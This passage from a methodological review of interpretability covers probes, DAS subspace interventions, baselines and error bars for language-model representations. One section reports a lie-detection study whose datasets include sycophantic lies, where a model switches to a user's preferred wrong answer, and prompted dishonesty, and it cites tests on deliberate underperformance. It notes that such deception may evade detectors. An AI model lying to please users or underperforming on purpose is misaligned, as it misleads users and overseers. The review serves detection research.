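Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no carry variable, and suggest that it could instead store one in a nonlinear form. The work on months, which used the same Llama model, offers a possible reason why the variable would be absent. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that help to compute sums as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit of the sum directly, and longer periods narrow down the rest. A model that adds this way may never compute the carry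 as a separate step.

### Sixty-four pairs for a carry subspace

A newer attempt to find the carry also did badly on held-out pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of its later training. Linear probes could read the carry from the activations with similar accuracy in an early checkpoint and the final one, but steering along the probes' directions didn't change the carry correctly.

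Dalton then used Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns which part of the activation to swap. In each pair of base and source problems, only one carried a 1 into a chosen column, and Dalton picked problems where reversing the carry should change only that column's digit. In 3,427 + 2,156 = 5,583, for example, the ones column carries a 1 into the tens. Without that carry, the answer should become 5,573. Dalton counted an intervention as successful only if it produced the complete predicted answer.

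The learned swap succeeded in 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) for the early checkpoint and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for the final one. Dalton also replaced entire activations at layer 27, over the eight tokens just before the model wrote out the relevant column, and got the predicted answer in none of 64 separate pairs.

A test on 64 pairs can rule out reliable control but is too small to measure weak control precisely. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0% to 8% for the early checkpoint and from 6% to 23% for the final one. For the full replacement, 0 out of 64 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Estimating a rate near 12.5% to within three percentage points would take about 470 pairs. Sixty-four pairs are also too few to show whether a subspace works for some columns or problem lengths but fails for others.

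The strict scoring also lowers the figures, because a swap that correctly changes the target digit but also changes another counts the same as one that does nothing. Dalton reports that DAS didn't consistently preserve the other digits. Scoring the target digit and the remaining digits separately, as RAVEL does with Cause and Iso, would show whether a failed swap was too weak or changed too much.

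A low held-out score shows a failure to transfer only if the subspace worked on its training pairs. If it failed there too, DAS never found a carry subspace at that location, so there was nothing to test on new problems. The training score is therefore worth reporting alongside the held-out score, even though it is poor evidence by itself.

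## Baselines, layer choice and error bars

An intervention that did nothing would score nearly 50 on RAVEL, so a score of 60 is less impressive than it sounds. Probe scores also need a baseline, and chance is a weak one even on new cities or templates, because the text alone may reveal the label.

Researchers commonly compare a probe with five baselines, each of which omits part of the original setup. If the probe only matches a baseline's score, the result is not evidence that the omitted part matters.

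| Baseline | What it leaves out | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the input text | the model | the wording alone predicts the label |
| Static word vectors (one fixed vector per word) | processing in context | associations between words are enough |
| Untrained model | some or all of what training taught the network | the input and the architecture are enough |
| Random directions | the fit | many other directions would do as well |
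| Control task | the concept, since the labels are arbitrary | the probe is memorising labels |

### Control tasks and what they miss

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Their measure is

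selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise.

Selectivity does not detect any shortcut that follows a rule. In the city example, a control task would give each of the 400 claims a random label. A direction for "these two names go together" would classify the real affirmative statements perfectly and would be no better at the random labels than a truth direction, so the two would have the same selectivity. Selectivity would fail to detect likelihood and obedience to an instruction for the same reason.

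Selectivity also adds little information when the test entities are new. As Hewitt and Liang point out, control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. If every test city is new, that limit is chance, so selectivity is accuracy minus a constant. The control is more useful for a split by template, where the test cities also occur in training.

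Researchers can also build control labels to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between activation and label. All 50 of the paper's main probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For the cities, shuffling truth labels among statements about the same country would show whether a probe detects anything beyond the country.

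A single shuffle of the labels may give an unusually high or low score by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles and moves whole sequences of labels together so that the control keeps any pattern within a sequence.

Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, doesn't always indicate a bad probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that reached 74.48% on random word labels, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly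 the labels can be encoded given the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to learn, and the paper reports that it avoids the tuning that selectivity requires.

### Untrained models and random directions

Hewitt and Liang built an untrained baseline by keeping ELMo's word embeddings and replacing its trained context layers with random ones. A linear probe on this baseline still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The probe could therefore reach nearly the same accuracy without trained context layers.

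The probes on the untrained network and the second layer had nearly the same accuracy, but their selectivity was 20.6 and 31.4 respectively, so they may have reached that accuracy in different ways. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second layer contains nothing more than the untrained network.

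Random directions are most useful as a control for interventions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so removing ten random directions may change far less than removing ten fitted ones, which would make the comparison unfair. Barenholtz therefore matched the share of variance removed. Taking out the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from static word vectors lowered the *R*² for place coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same share of variance along random directions left *R*² almost unchanged, as did repeating the original procedure with word vectors assigned to the wrong places.

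### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg combines the text baseline with an upper limit. The floor is the best score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, such as the spelling of a place name. The ceiling is the best score achievable from everything the model received. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's share of it is

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that only matches the floor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

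Garg applied this to published probes and calculated the floors from the text or game moves, without a language model. For place names, the floor came from counts of two- to four-character sequences. The ceiling for the text datasets is unknown, so Garg set it to 1. Scores for places are *R*² and the others are accuracies.

| Published probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
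| Places worldwide, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States, Llama-2-70B | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Othello board, discs labelled black or white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, discs labelled mine or theirs, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
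| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The evidence that the probe detects truth depends on testing it on a new kind of statement. Within Marks and Tegmark's datasets of number comparisons, a text classifier predicted the labels from wording alone with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there means little. On Spanish translations, the classifier fell to chance while the probe kept working.

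A floor can also fall below chance on a counterfactual combination. Garg's text classifier, trained on affirmative city statements, had an accuracy of 0.35 on negated ones because it had memorised which names go together. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe scored 0.75 on the same test with LLaMA-2-13B, but 0.37 with LLaMA-2-70B. Dividing by the headroom makes no sense when the floor is below chance, so Garg compares the scores directly.

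The Othello probes predict the board state from the activations of a small model trained on lists of moves. A move in Othello can flip the opponent's discs, but Garg's baseline labels each disc by who placed it, without accounting for flips. The linear probe that classifies discs as black or white is less accurate than this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. A linear probe recovers nearly all the information that flips add when the labels instead specify whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or the opponent.

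The choice of baseline can change how well a probe appears to perform. A nonlinear probe that classified discs as black or white was 89% accurate. This closes 72% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy when the baseline uses only the move number and the square, but only 45% when the baseline also uses who placed each disc. Garg recommends declaring the baseline before looking at the probe's score, or reporting several baselines from weakest to strongest.

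The published user-demographics probes predict a person's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations during a conversation. The text floors ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, and all four main probes scored within the floors' 95% confidence intervals. But language models had written these conversations to reveal the attributes, so a high floor was almost guaranteed. Testing whether the model represents its user would require conversations where the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

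The share of headroom is unstable when the headroom is this small. A second age probe scored 0.96, two points below the floor, which gave it a share of −0.78. Setting the ceiling to 1 also makes a positive share too low, and a weak text classifier makes it too high. Because of this instability and bias, the raw scores should appear next to the share.

### When the ceiling falls

A drop in a held-out score can come from the data rather than the representation. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies. The model received each study's result and sampling variance but had to infer the heterogeneity, or how much the true effect varied between studies. The probe predicted a measure of the studies' combined precision, which depends on both kinds of variation. The floor was the score achievable from the sampling variances alone. Garg specified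 the simulation, so Garg could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly.

| Largest model | Original conditions | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the achievable score as before, although its raw score fell by more than a third. The noisier studies contained much less information about the heterogeneity, so no method could have scored above 0.47. The drop in raw score therefore does not by itself show that the representation fails under new conditions.

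The error of the model's own predictions grew from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a method that knows the true heterogeneity. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the heterogeneity was harder to infer from the data. Garg didn't calculate the smallest achievable error, so it remains possible that the model also became worse at using what it had inferred.

### Static word vectors

A text classifier trained only on the probe's examples has no information about the world beyond them. Static word vectors are a different kind of baseline because they summarise which words appear together in billions of words of text. Barenholtz tested them with the same kind of linear probe used on Llama-2's activations, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures.

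Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz then tried one vector per Wikipedia article, so two places called Paris have different vectors. These scored 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death.

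Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding, even on unseen entities, can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations between words, but doesn't claim that language models lack world models. Barenholtz also acknowledges that the article vectors have an advantage because they come with the entity already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Llama-2-7B was much more precise, with a median error of about 760 km for places compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

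If a probe on the model's activations is only as accurate as a probe on static word vectors, its accuracy is not evidence that the model builds a map by processing text in context. The weaker claim that location is linearly readable still holds, because the word vectors may contain real geographic information too.

Baselines need to be tested on the same held-out groups as the probe. On randomly chosen historical figures, the article vectors and Llama-2-7B performed almost equally well. Llama-2-7B's advantage showed only when Barenholtz held out whole periods of history. Its *R*² then stayed positive, at 0.19, while the article vectors' fell to −0.27.

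Baselines can stay high even after obvious keywords are removed. In stories that never named the character's emotion, averaged word vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A better-chosen contrast can lower the baseline. Word vectors distinguished sentences about pain from a mixed set of controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, but the AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.71 when the contrast was sentences about intense positive experiences. The original study reports that all 25 of its language models could distinguish pain from intense positive experiences.

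Both the spelling baseline and the averaged word vector baseline are needed. Garg's spelling baseline scored 0.61 for places worldwide, slightly higher than averaged word vectors, though the two papers used different decoders and somewhat different sets of names.

### Choosing the layer, subspace size and threshold

A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the result. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 at each of a model's 32 layers, and each measured value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 32 measured values will average about 0.86. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

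The remedy is to make choices on a third set of examples. With 200 cities, for example, the researcher can fit directions on 120, choose the layer on another 40, and score the chosen direction once on the last 40.

This third set must also be split by group. If it shares cities with the training set, layer selection will favour layers where the probe can recognise those cities. Hewitt and Liang's results show how this could happen. Their probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer. The lie-detection audit had a similar weakness, since most of its layers were chosen on held-out examples that contained the training data's shortcuts.

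Choosing the subspace size raises the same problem. A large subspace can encode each training city separately, so testing on those cities would favour large subspaces whether or not they generalise.

A threshold also needs to be tested on new groups, since it can fail on new templates even when the AUROC doesn't drop. The researcher might choose a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on the selection templates, then report the false-alarm rate on the test templates.

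The groups used to choose a layer should also differ from the training groups in the same way the test groups do, because a layer's performance on new cities is weak evidence of its performance on new templates. Sometimes no suitable selection set exists. For the random split, Barenholtz chose layers on part of the training data. That data included every continent, so Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance at 60% of the model's depth for the tests on held-out continents.

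A poor selection set can lead to choosing a weaker baseline, as happened with Garg's text baseline for negated city statements. Garg chose between several classifiers using affirmative statements with new city–country pairs, on which none of them worked. The chosen classifier's goodness-of-fit score was 0.035, negligibly higher than the linear classifier's 0.001. On the negated statements, the chosen classifier's accuracy was 0.35 and the linear classifier's was 0.47.

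When there are few groups, each can be used for fitting, layer selection and testing in different runs. With six template families, a researcher can set one aside for testing and hold out each of the other five in turn, fitting a direction at every layer on the remaining four and scoring it on the held-out family. The researcher then picks the layer with the best average score, refits its direction on all five families and scores it once on the sixth. Repeating this with each family set aside gives six test scores and shows whether the best layer changes between runs.

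Baselines need the same care, because a badly tuned text classifier will score too low and make the probe look better than it is.

### Error bars from four templates

Suppose a frozen direction classifies 500 new entities in each of four held-out templates, with accuracies of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.62. The mean is 0.85. Two common methods for computing a 95% interval around this mean give widths that differ by a factor of about 16.

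The first treats all 2,000 answers as independent:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) ≈ 0.016

The second treats the four template accuracies as the sample. Their standard deviation is 0.155, and with only four values the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96:

3.18 × 0.155 / √4 ≈ 0.25

The interval of ±0.016 applies to claims about these four templates and new entities like the ones tested, which may be enough for a company that will always use the same four prompts. But the calculation assumes 2,000 different entities. If the same 500 appear in every template, one obscure city may cause four errors, and the interval could be as wide as ±0.022. Resampling whole entities, each with its four answers, accounts for this correlation.

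The ±0.25 interval is appropriate for a claim about new templates. It runs from 0.60 to 1.10, and the impossible upper end suggests that four templates can't establish much. The interval is also valid only if the four resemble a random sample of the templates that matter, which is doubtful if the researcher wrote them all in one sitting.

Testing more entities would barely narrow the interval for the second claim. With 5,000 entities per template, the first interval would shrink to ±0.005, but the second would stay near ±0.25. With 20 templates that varied as much as these four, the second would shrink to about ±0.07.

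Studies with many groups can estimate error bars by resampling whole groups with replacement and recalculating the score each time. Barenholtz resampled countries and centuries, and Garg resampled Othello games, New York building complexes and creators of songs, films and books. Resampling works poorly with four templates, because 32% of the resamples would leave out the one that scored 0.62.

A comparison with a baseline can be much more precise than either score alone. Suppose a text classifier scores 0.85, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.50 on the same four templates. The probe then leads by 0.10, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12, an average of 0.10 with an interval across templates of only ±0.02. The probe's advantage over the text classifier looks consistent, even though its accuracy on another template would still be hard to predict. Separate intervals for the probe and the baseline would hide that consistency.

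Researchers should also report the worst group's score. Three of the four templates score at least 0.90 and one scores 0.62, so the mean of 0.85 describes none of them. With 500 entities, the 0.62 has an interval of about ±0.04, so sampling error in the entities can't explain the gap.

The worst group's score is less informative when there are many small groups. If 50 templates all had a true accuracy of 0.85 and the researcher tested 20 entities in each, the lowest score would be around 0.67 by chance. Publishing every group's score and size lets readers allow for this, and testing the worst template again on new entities shows whether the failure is real.

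## What a failed test shows and what a passed test leaves open

A truth direction that works almost perfectly on familiar statements may work badly on new ones for at least five reasons. Only some of them count against the claim that the direction tracks truth, so the failure alone doesn't show that it tracked something else.

### Five causes of failure

| Cause | Frozen direction on the new cases | Probe refitted on the new cases | Deciding check |
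|---|---|---|---|
| Only the offset moved | AUROC holds, but accuracy falls at the old cut-off | good | reset the cut-off with a few labelled new cases |
| The direction tracked a shortcut | poor, or reversed where the shortcut reverses | good | score the direction against the shortcut's labels |
| The model encodes the concept differently in the new setting | poor | good | rule out the listed shortcuts, then fit one direction to both settings |
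| The activations lack the information | near chance | near chance | confirm that the text still determines the label, then try other layers and tokens |
| The new data carry less information | lower | lower by a similar amount | estimate the best achievable score |

The offset is the easiest to check. If a new cut-off restores the accuracy, the direction itself was never at fault.

A refitted probe needs its own held-out groups, because it too can succeed by using a shortcut in the new data. A failed refit is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the researcher may have too few examples or, as with Jayabahu's inferred bit, may be reading from a layer that is too early.

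Sometimes the new text doesn't determine the label. Several American states have a town called Springfield, so "Springfield is in Illinois" has no definite truth value without more context. A lower score on such statements reflects a lower maximum possible score, as with the noisier studies in Garg's simulation.

A shortcut and a change of encoding are the hardest causes to tell apart, because in both cases a frozen direction fails and a refitted one succeeds. If the frozen direction's AUROC is near 0, that suggests a reversed shortcut, as with the negated city statements, while an AUROC near 0.5 is consistent with a perpendicular encoding. Scoring the direction against the shortcut's labels gives better evidence, but only on a test set where the shortcut sometimes agrees with the concept and sometimes doesn't. Negated city statements alone are not enough, because the names in them go together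 exactly when the statement is false.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied failed transfer on a larger scale, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its FLEED collection covers five kinds of truth: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a fictional truth, and "A triangle has three sides" is a definitional one. The collection has 4,000 ethical statements and about 1,200 of each other kind.

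Ying and colleagues added two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic one, the model first answers a science or mathematics question without context. It gets the question again from a user who claims expertise and states a preferred answer. The model's answer counts as a lie if it switches to the user's choice. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so the model's true statements count as lies. Ying and colleagues also used three existing tests, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

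| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | new examples from that domain | above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | the other four | high |
| One of the five kinds of truth | sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | every domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

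The scores above 0.95 show that the activations contain information about the label in every domain and that the data contain enough of it. A uniform shift in the probe's outputs wouldn't change the AUROC, so it can't explain the failure either. The remaining explanations are that the probe learned a shortcut or that the label is encoded differently across domains.

The score of 0.28 depends heavily on how the dataset defines a lie. Every true statement in the expectation-inverted data has the label "lie", so honesty and factual truth are exact opposites there. A probe that learned only factual truth would learn it with the sign reversed and score 0 on the five kinds of truth. A probe that learned only whether a statement meets the user's expectation should score close to 1, assuming users normally expect true statements. The actual score fits a mixture of the two in which factual truth has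 more weight.

Ying and colleagues conclude from the joint probe that general truth directions exist, and that poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule them out. They are right that one direction can rank the examples correctly in every domain. But this direction can't represent only factual truth, because the expectation-inverted labels contradict factual truth. A feature for "this statement meets the user's expectation" would fit both those labels and the five kinds of truth.

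The joint direction also needn't correspond to a single feature in the model. Suppose activations are (*t*, 0) in one domain and (0, *t*) in another, where *t* is 1 for true and −1 for false. A direction fitted to either domain scores 0.5 on the other, yet the direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. To test for a shared feature, the researcher has to leave a whole domain out of the joint training. Ying and colleagues report one comparison close to this, in which probes trained on the FLEED statements except the ethical ones had an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lies. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

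The same comparison gave 0.74 on the base model, before its developers trained it to be an assistant. The later training may therefore have changed how the model encodes sycophantic lying, making that encoding less similar to those of other kinds of falsehood.

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different breadth by applying null-space projection, which removes one fitted direction after another, to all the domains together. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate across domains, and several later ones also worked in every domain. After removing these shared directions, the researchers still found others that worked well in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. Some of these narrow directions may reflect writing style, because a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the FLEED statements. A classifier trained on the text alone would show how much the wording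 reveals.

The paper also reports that the geometry of two probes almost perfectly predicts transfer between them. Ordinary cosine similarity explains 56% of the variance in AUROC, while a weighted version explains 98%:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w*<sub>A</sub>, *w*<sub>B</sub>) = *w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>B</sub> / √(*w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>A</sub> · *w*<sub>B</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the probes from the training and test domains, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since *w*<sub>B</sub> separates the test labels almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of *w*<sub>B</sub> must separate them well too. The 98% therefore largely restates the transfer results, and calculating it requires a probe already fitted to the new domain.

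Finally, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the output. If so, a direction could pass every reading test in the table even though the model doesn't use it.

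### An intervention through a dormant unit

Passing an intervention test doesn't fully settle whether the model uses a direction either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain why in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*). The output weights on the three units are 0, 2 and 1, so the network returns *x*.

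The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input, but it is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 for every input. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps in the source's value along different directions, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| Direction of the swap | Activation afterwards | Output |
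|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap produces exactly the output a researcher would predict if the direction carried the input, although it doesn't change the third unit. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit. Because the direction combines the first two units equally, the swap adds half of that difference, 2, to each. The change to the first unit doesn't affect the output, but the change to the second raises it by 4.

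Unseen inputs can't expose this. For any base *x* and source *x*′, the activation after the swap is

((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

and the output is 2(*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′. The direction relies on the network's weights and not on any memorised pair, so it works equally well on new numbers.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the kind of Mary-and-John sentence that *MIB* also uses, where the correct answer is the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched the residual stream (the main activation passed from layer to layer) and the hidden units of the feed-forward block, both at layer 8. Earlier research had found that this block contributes little to the task.

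The main measure is the percentage by which a swap reduces the model's log-odds for the correct name over the other one. At 0% the log-odds are unchanged, and above 100% the model on average favors the wrong name, as intended. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

| Swap | Feed-forward block: preference removed | Answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Answers flipped |
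|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The second row is the check that Makelov and colleagues propose. The feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix reduces them to 768 numbers before adding the result to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it, then repeated the swap with the perpendicular part alone. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared. Swapping the block's whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

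The same check is harder in the residual stream, where every direction feeds into some later part of the model. Makelov and colleagues instead kept the 192 dimensions that three attention heads use to select the name. They could do this only because earlier work had identified those heads.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends searching in the residual stream, since every earlier contribution at that token passes through it, and checking more than the model's final output to confirm the result. It says similar misleading directions are likely in many feed-forward blocks that lie between two components that pass a feature from one to the other. It reports finding one in GPT-2 even after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers.

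### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information, and argue that the check can also reject good explanations.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the three-unit network. Its output depends only on the part of the activation that lies along (0, 2, 1), so the check discards the perpendicular part. This shortens the third unit's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap with the shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject the third unit even though it carries the input.

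By the same calculation, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the check ranks the two in the wrong order. But the losses arise only because the remaining vectors are shorter than 1, the length normally used for a swap. After rescaling to length 1, both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both swaps give the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the loss. Either way, the check can't separate the two directions here. It has more power in GPT-2, where the connected space has 768 dimensions instead of one.

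Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can turn the suspect direction into the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream. They argue that this would give a worse explanation, because different components of language models tend to do different jobs.

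In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the feed-forward block flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that a swap lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about 50% of the preference for it without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the lost preference, arguing that several components usually share a task, so three such components together could change the answer. The two groups agree on the measurements, and Wu and colleagues' own search flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block.

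In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on others. This is a fair criticism of the facts experiment, but it doesn't apply to the one with names.

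Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The most important evidence on whether the model uses a direction is the −8% from swapping the block's whole activation. On ordinary inputs, the block contributes little to the model's choice of name. A swap along one direction can show that the block is able to affect that choice without showing that it normally does.

### When the map does the work

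DAS looks for a subspace by rotating the activation, which is a linear operation. Some concepts may be encoded nonlinearly, so a researcher might replace the rotation with a more flexible map. The researcher uses the map to convert an activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back with the inverse map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, this test can match any network to any algorithm for the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

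- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Roughly, the proof uses a map that carries out the algorithm's computation itself. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the map can determine the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. Such a map could produce a coordinate for "Tokyo's continent" even if the network has no separate feature for continents.

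The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore used an invertible neural network to learn maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task of choosing between two names. The learned maps produced the predicted answer almost every time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

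Training such a map sometimes failed. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that first copies one input. For one of five further training runs of the largest Pythia model, the researchers couldn't find a good map, although the model had learned the names task.

The maps also worked on unseen sentences, but the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing with the 410-million-parameter model, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random network. On the trained network, a flexible map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked reasonably well. Splitting by name therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which splitting by sentence had not done. A plausible reason is that in a random network the map has to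 learn how to produce each name separately.

Restricting the map to be linear also restores some of the test's power. On the names task, linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy. They could also distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to calculate either

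(*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*)

or the equivalent

*B* and (*A* or *C*)

Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm that each network had learned. For the algorithm it had not learned, they scored about 0.75 in one network and about 0.65 in the other. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks.

Restricting the test to linear maps doesn't show that the model encodes its concepts linearly. On the vector-comparison task, linear maps did much worse in the last layer, while flexible ones stayed near perfect. The network may have switched to a nonlinear encoding, or the flexible map may have done the comparison itself. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may do some computation that the model doesn't. The misleading direction in the three-unit network is linear, so the restriction can't exclude it.

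### Rivals against tests

The table below shows how a clean pass on each test affects each rival explanation. "Excluded" means the rival couldn't produce the pass by itself. "Weakened" means the test detects the rival only partly or only in some designs. "Untouched" means the rival would produce a pass as easily as the concept would. The swaps use new entities from familiar groups, in familiar templates.

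| Rival | New entities, whole groups held out | New template families | Missing combinations | Swaps with new entities | Swaps without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised label for each entity | excluded | untouched | weakened | excluded | excluded |
| Membership of a group, such as a country | excluded | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Format of the training prompts | untouched | excluded | untouched | untouched | untouched |
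| A listed shortcut, such as "these names go together" | untouched | untouched | excluded | untouched | untouched |
| The concept mixed with some of that shortcut | untouched | untouched | weakened | weakened | weakened |
| A shortcut that is constant across every tested cell | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Information that is readable but unused | untouched | untouched | untouched | excluded | excluded |
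| Unused information that activates a dormant path | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | weakened |
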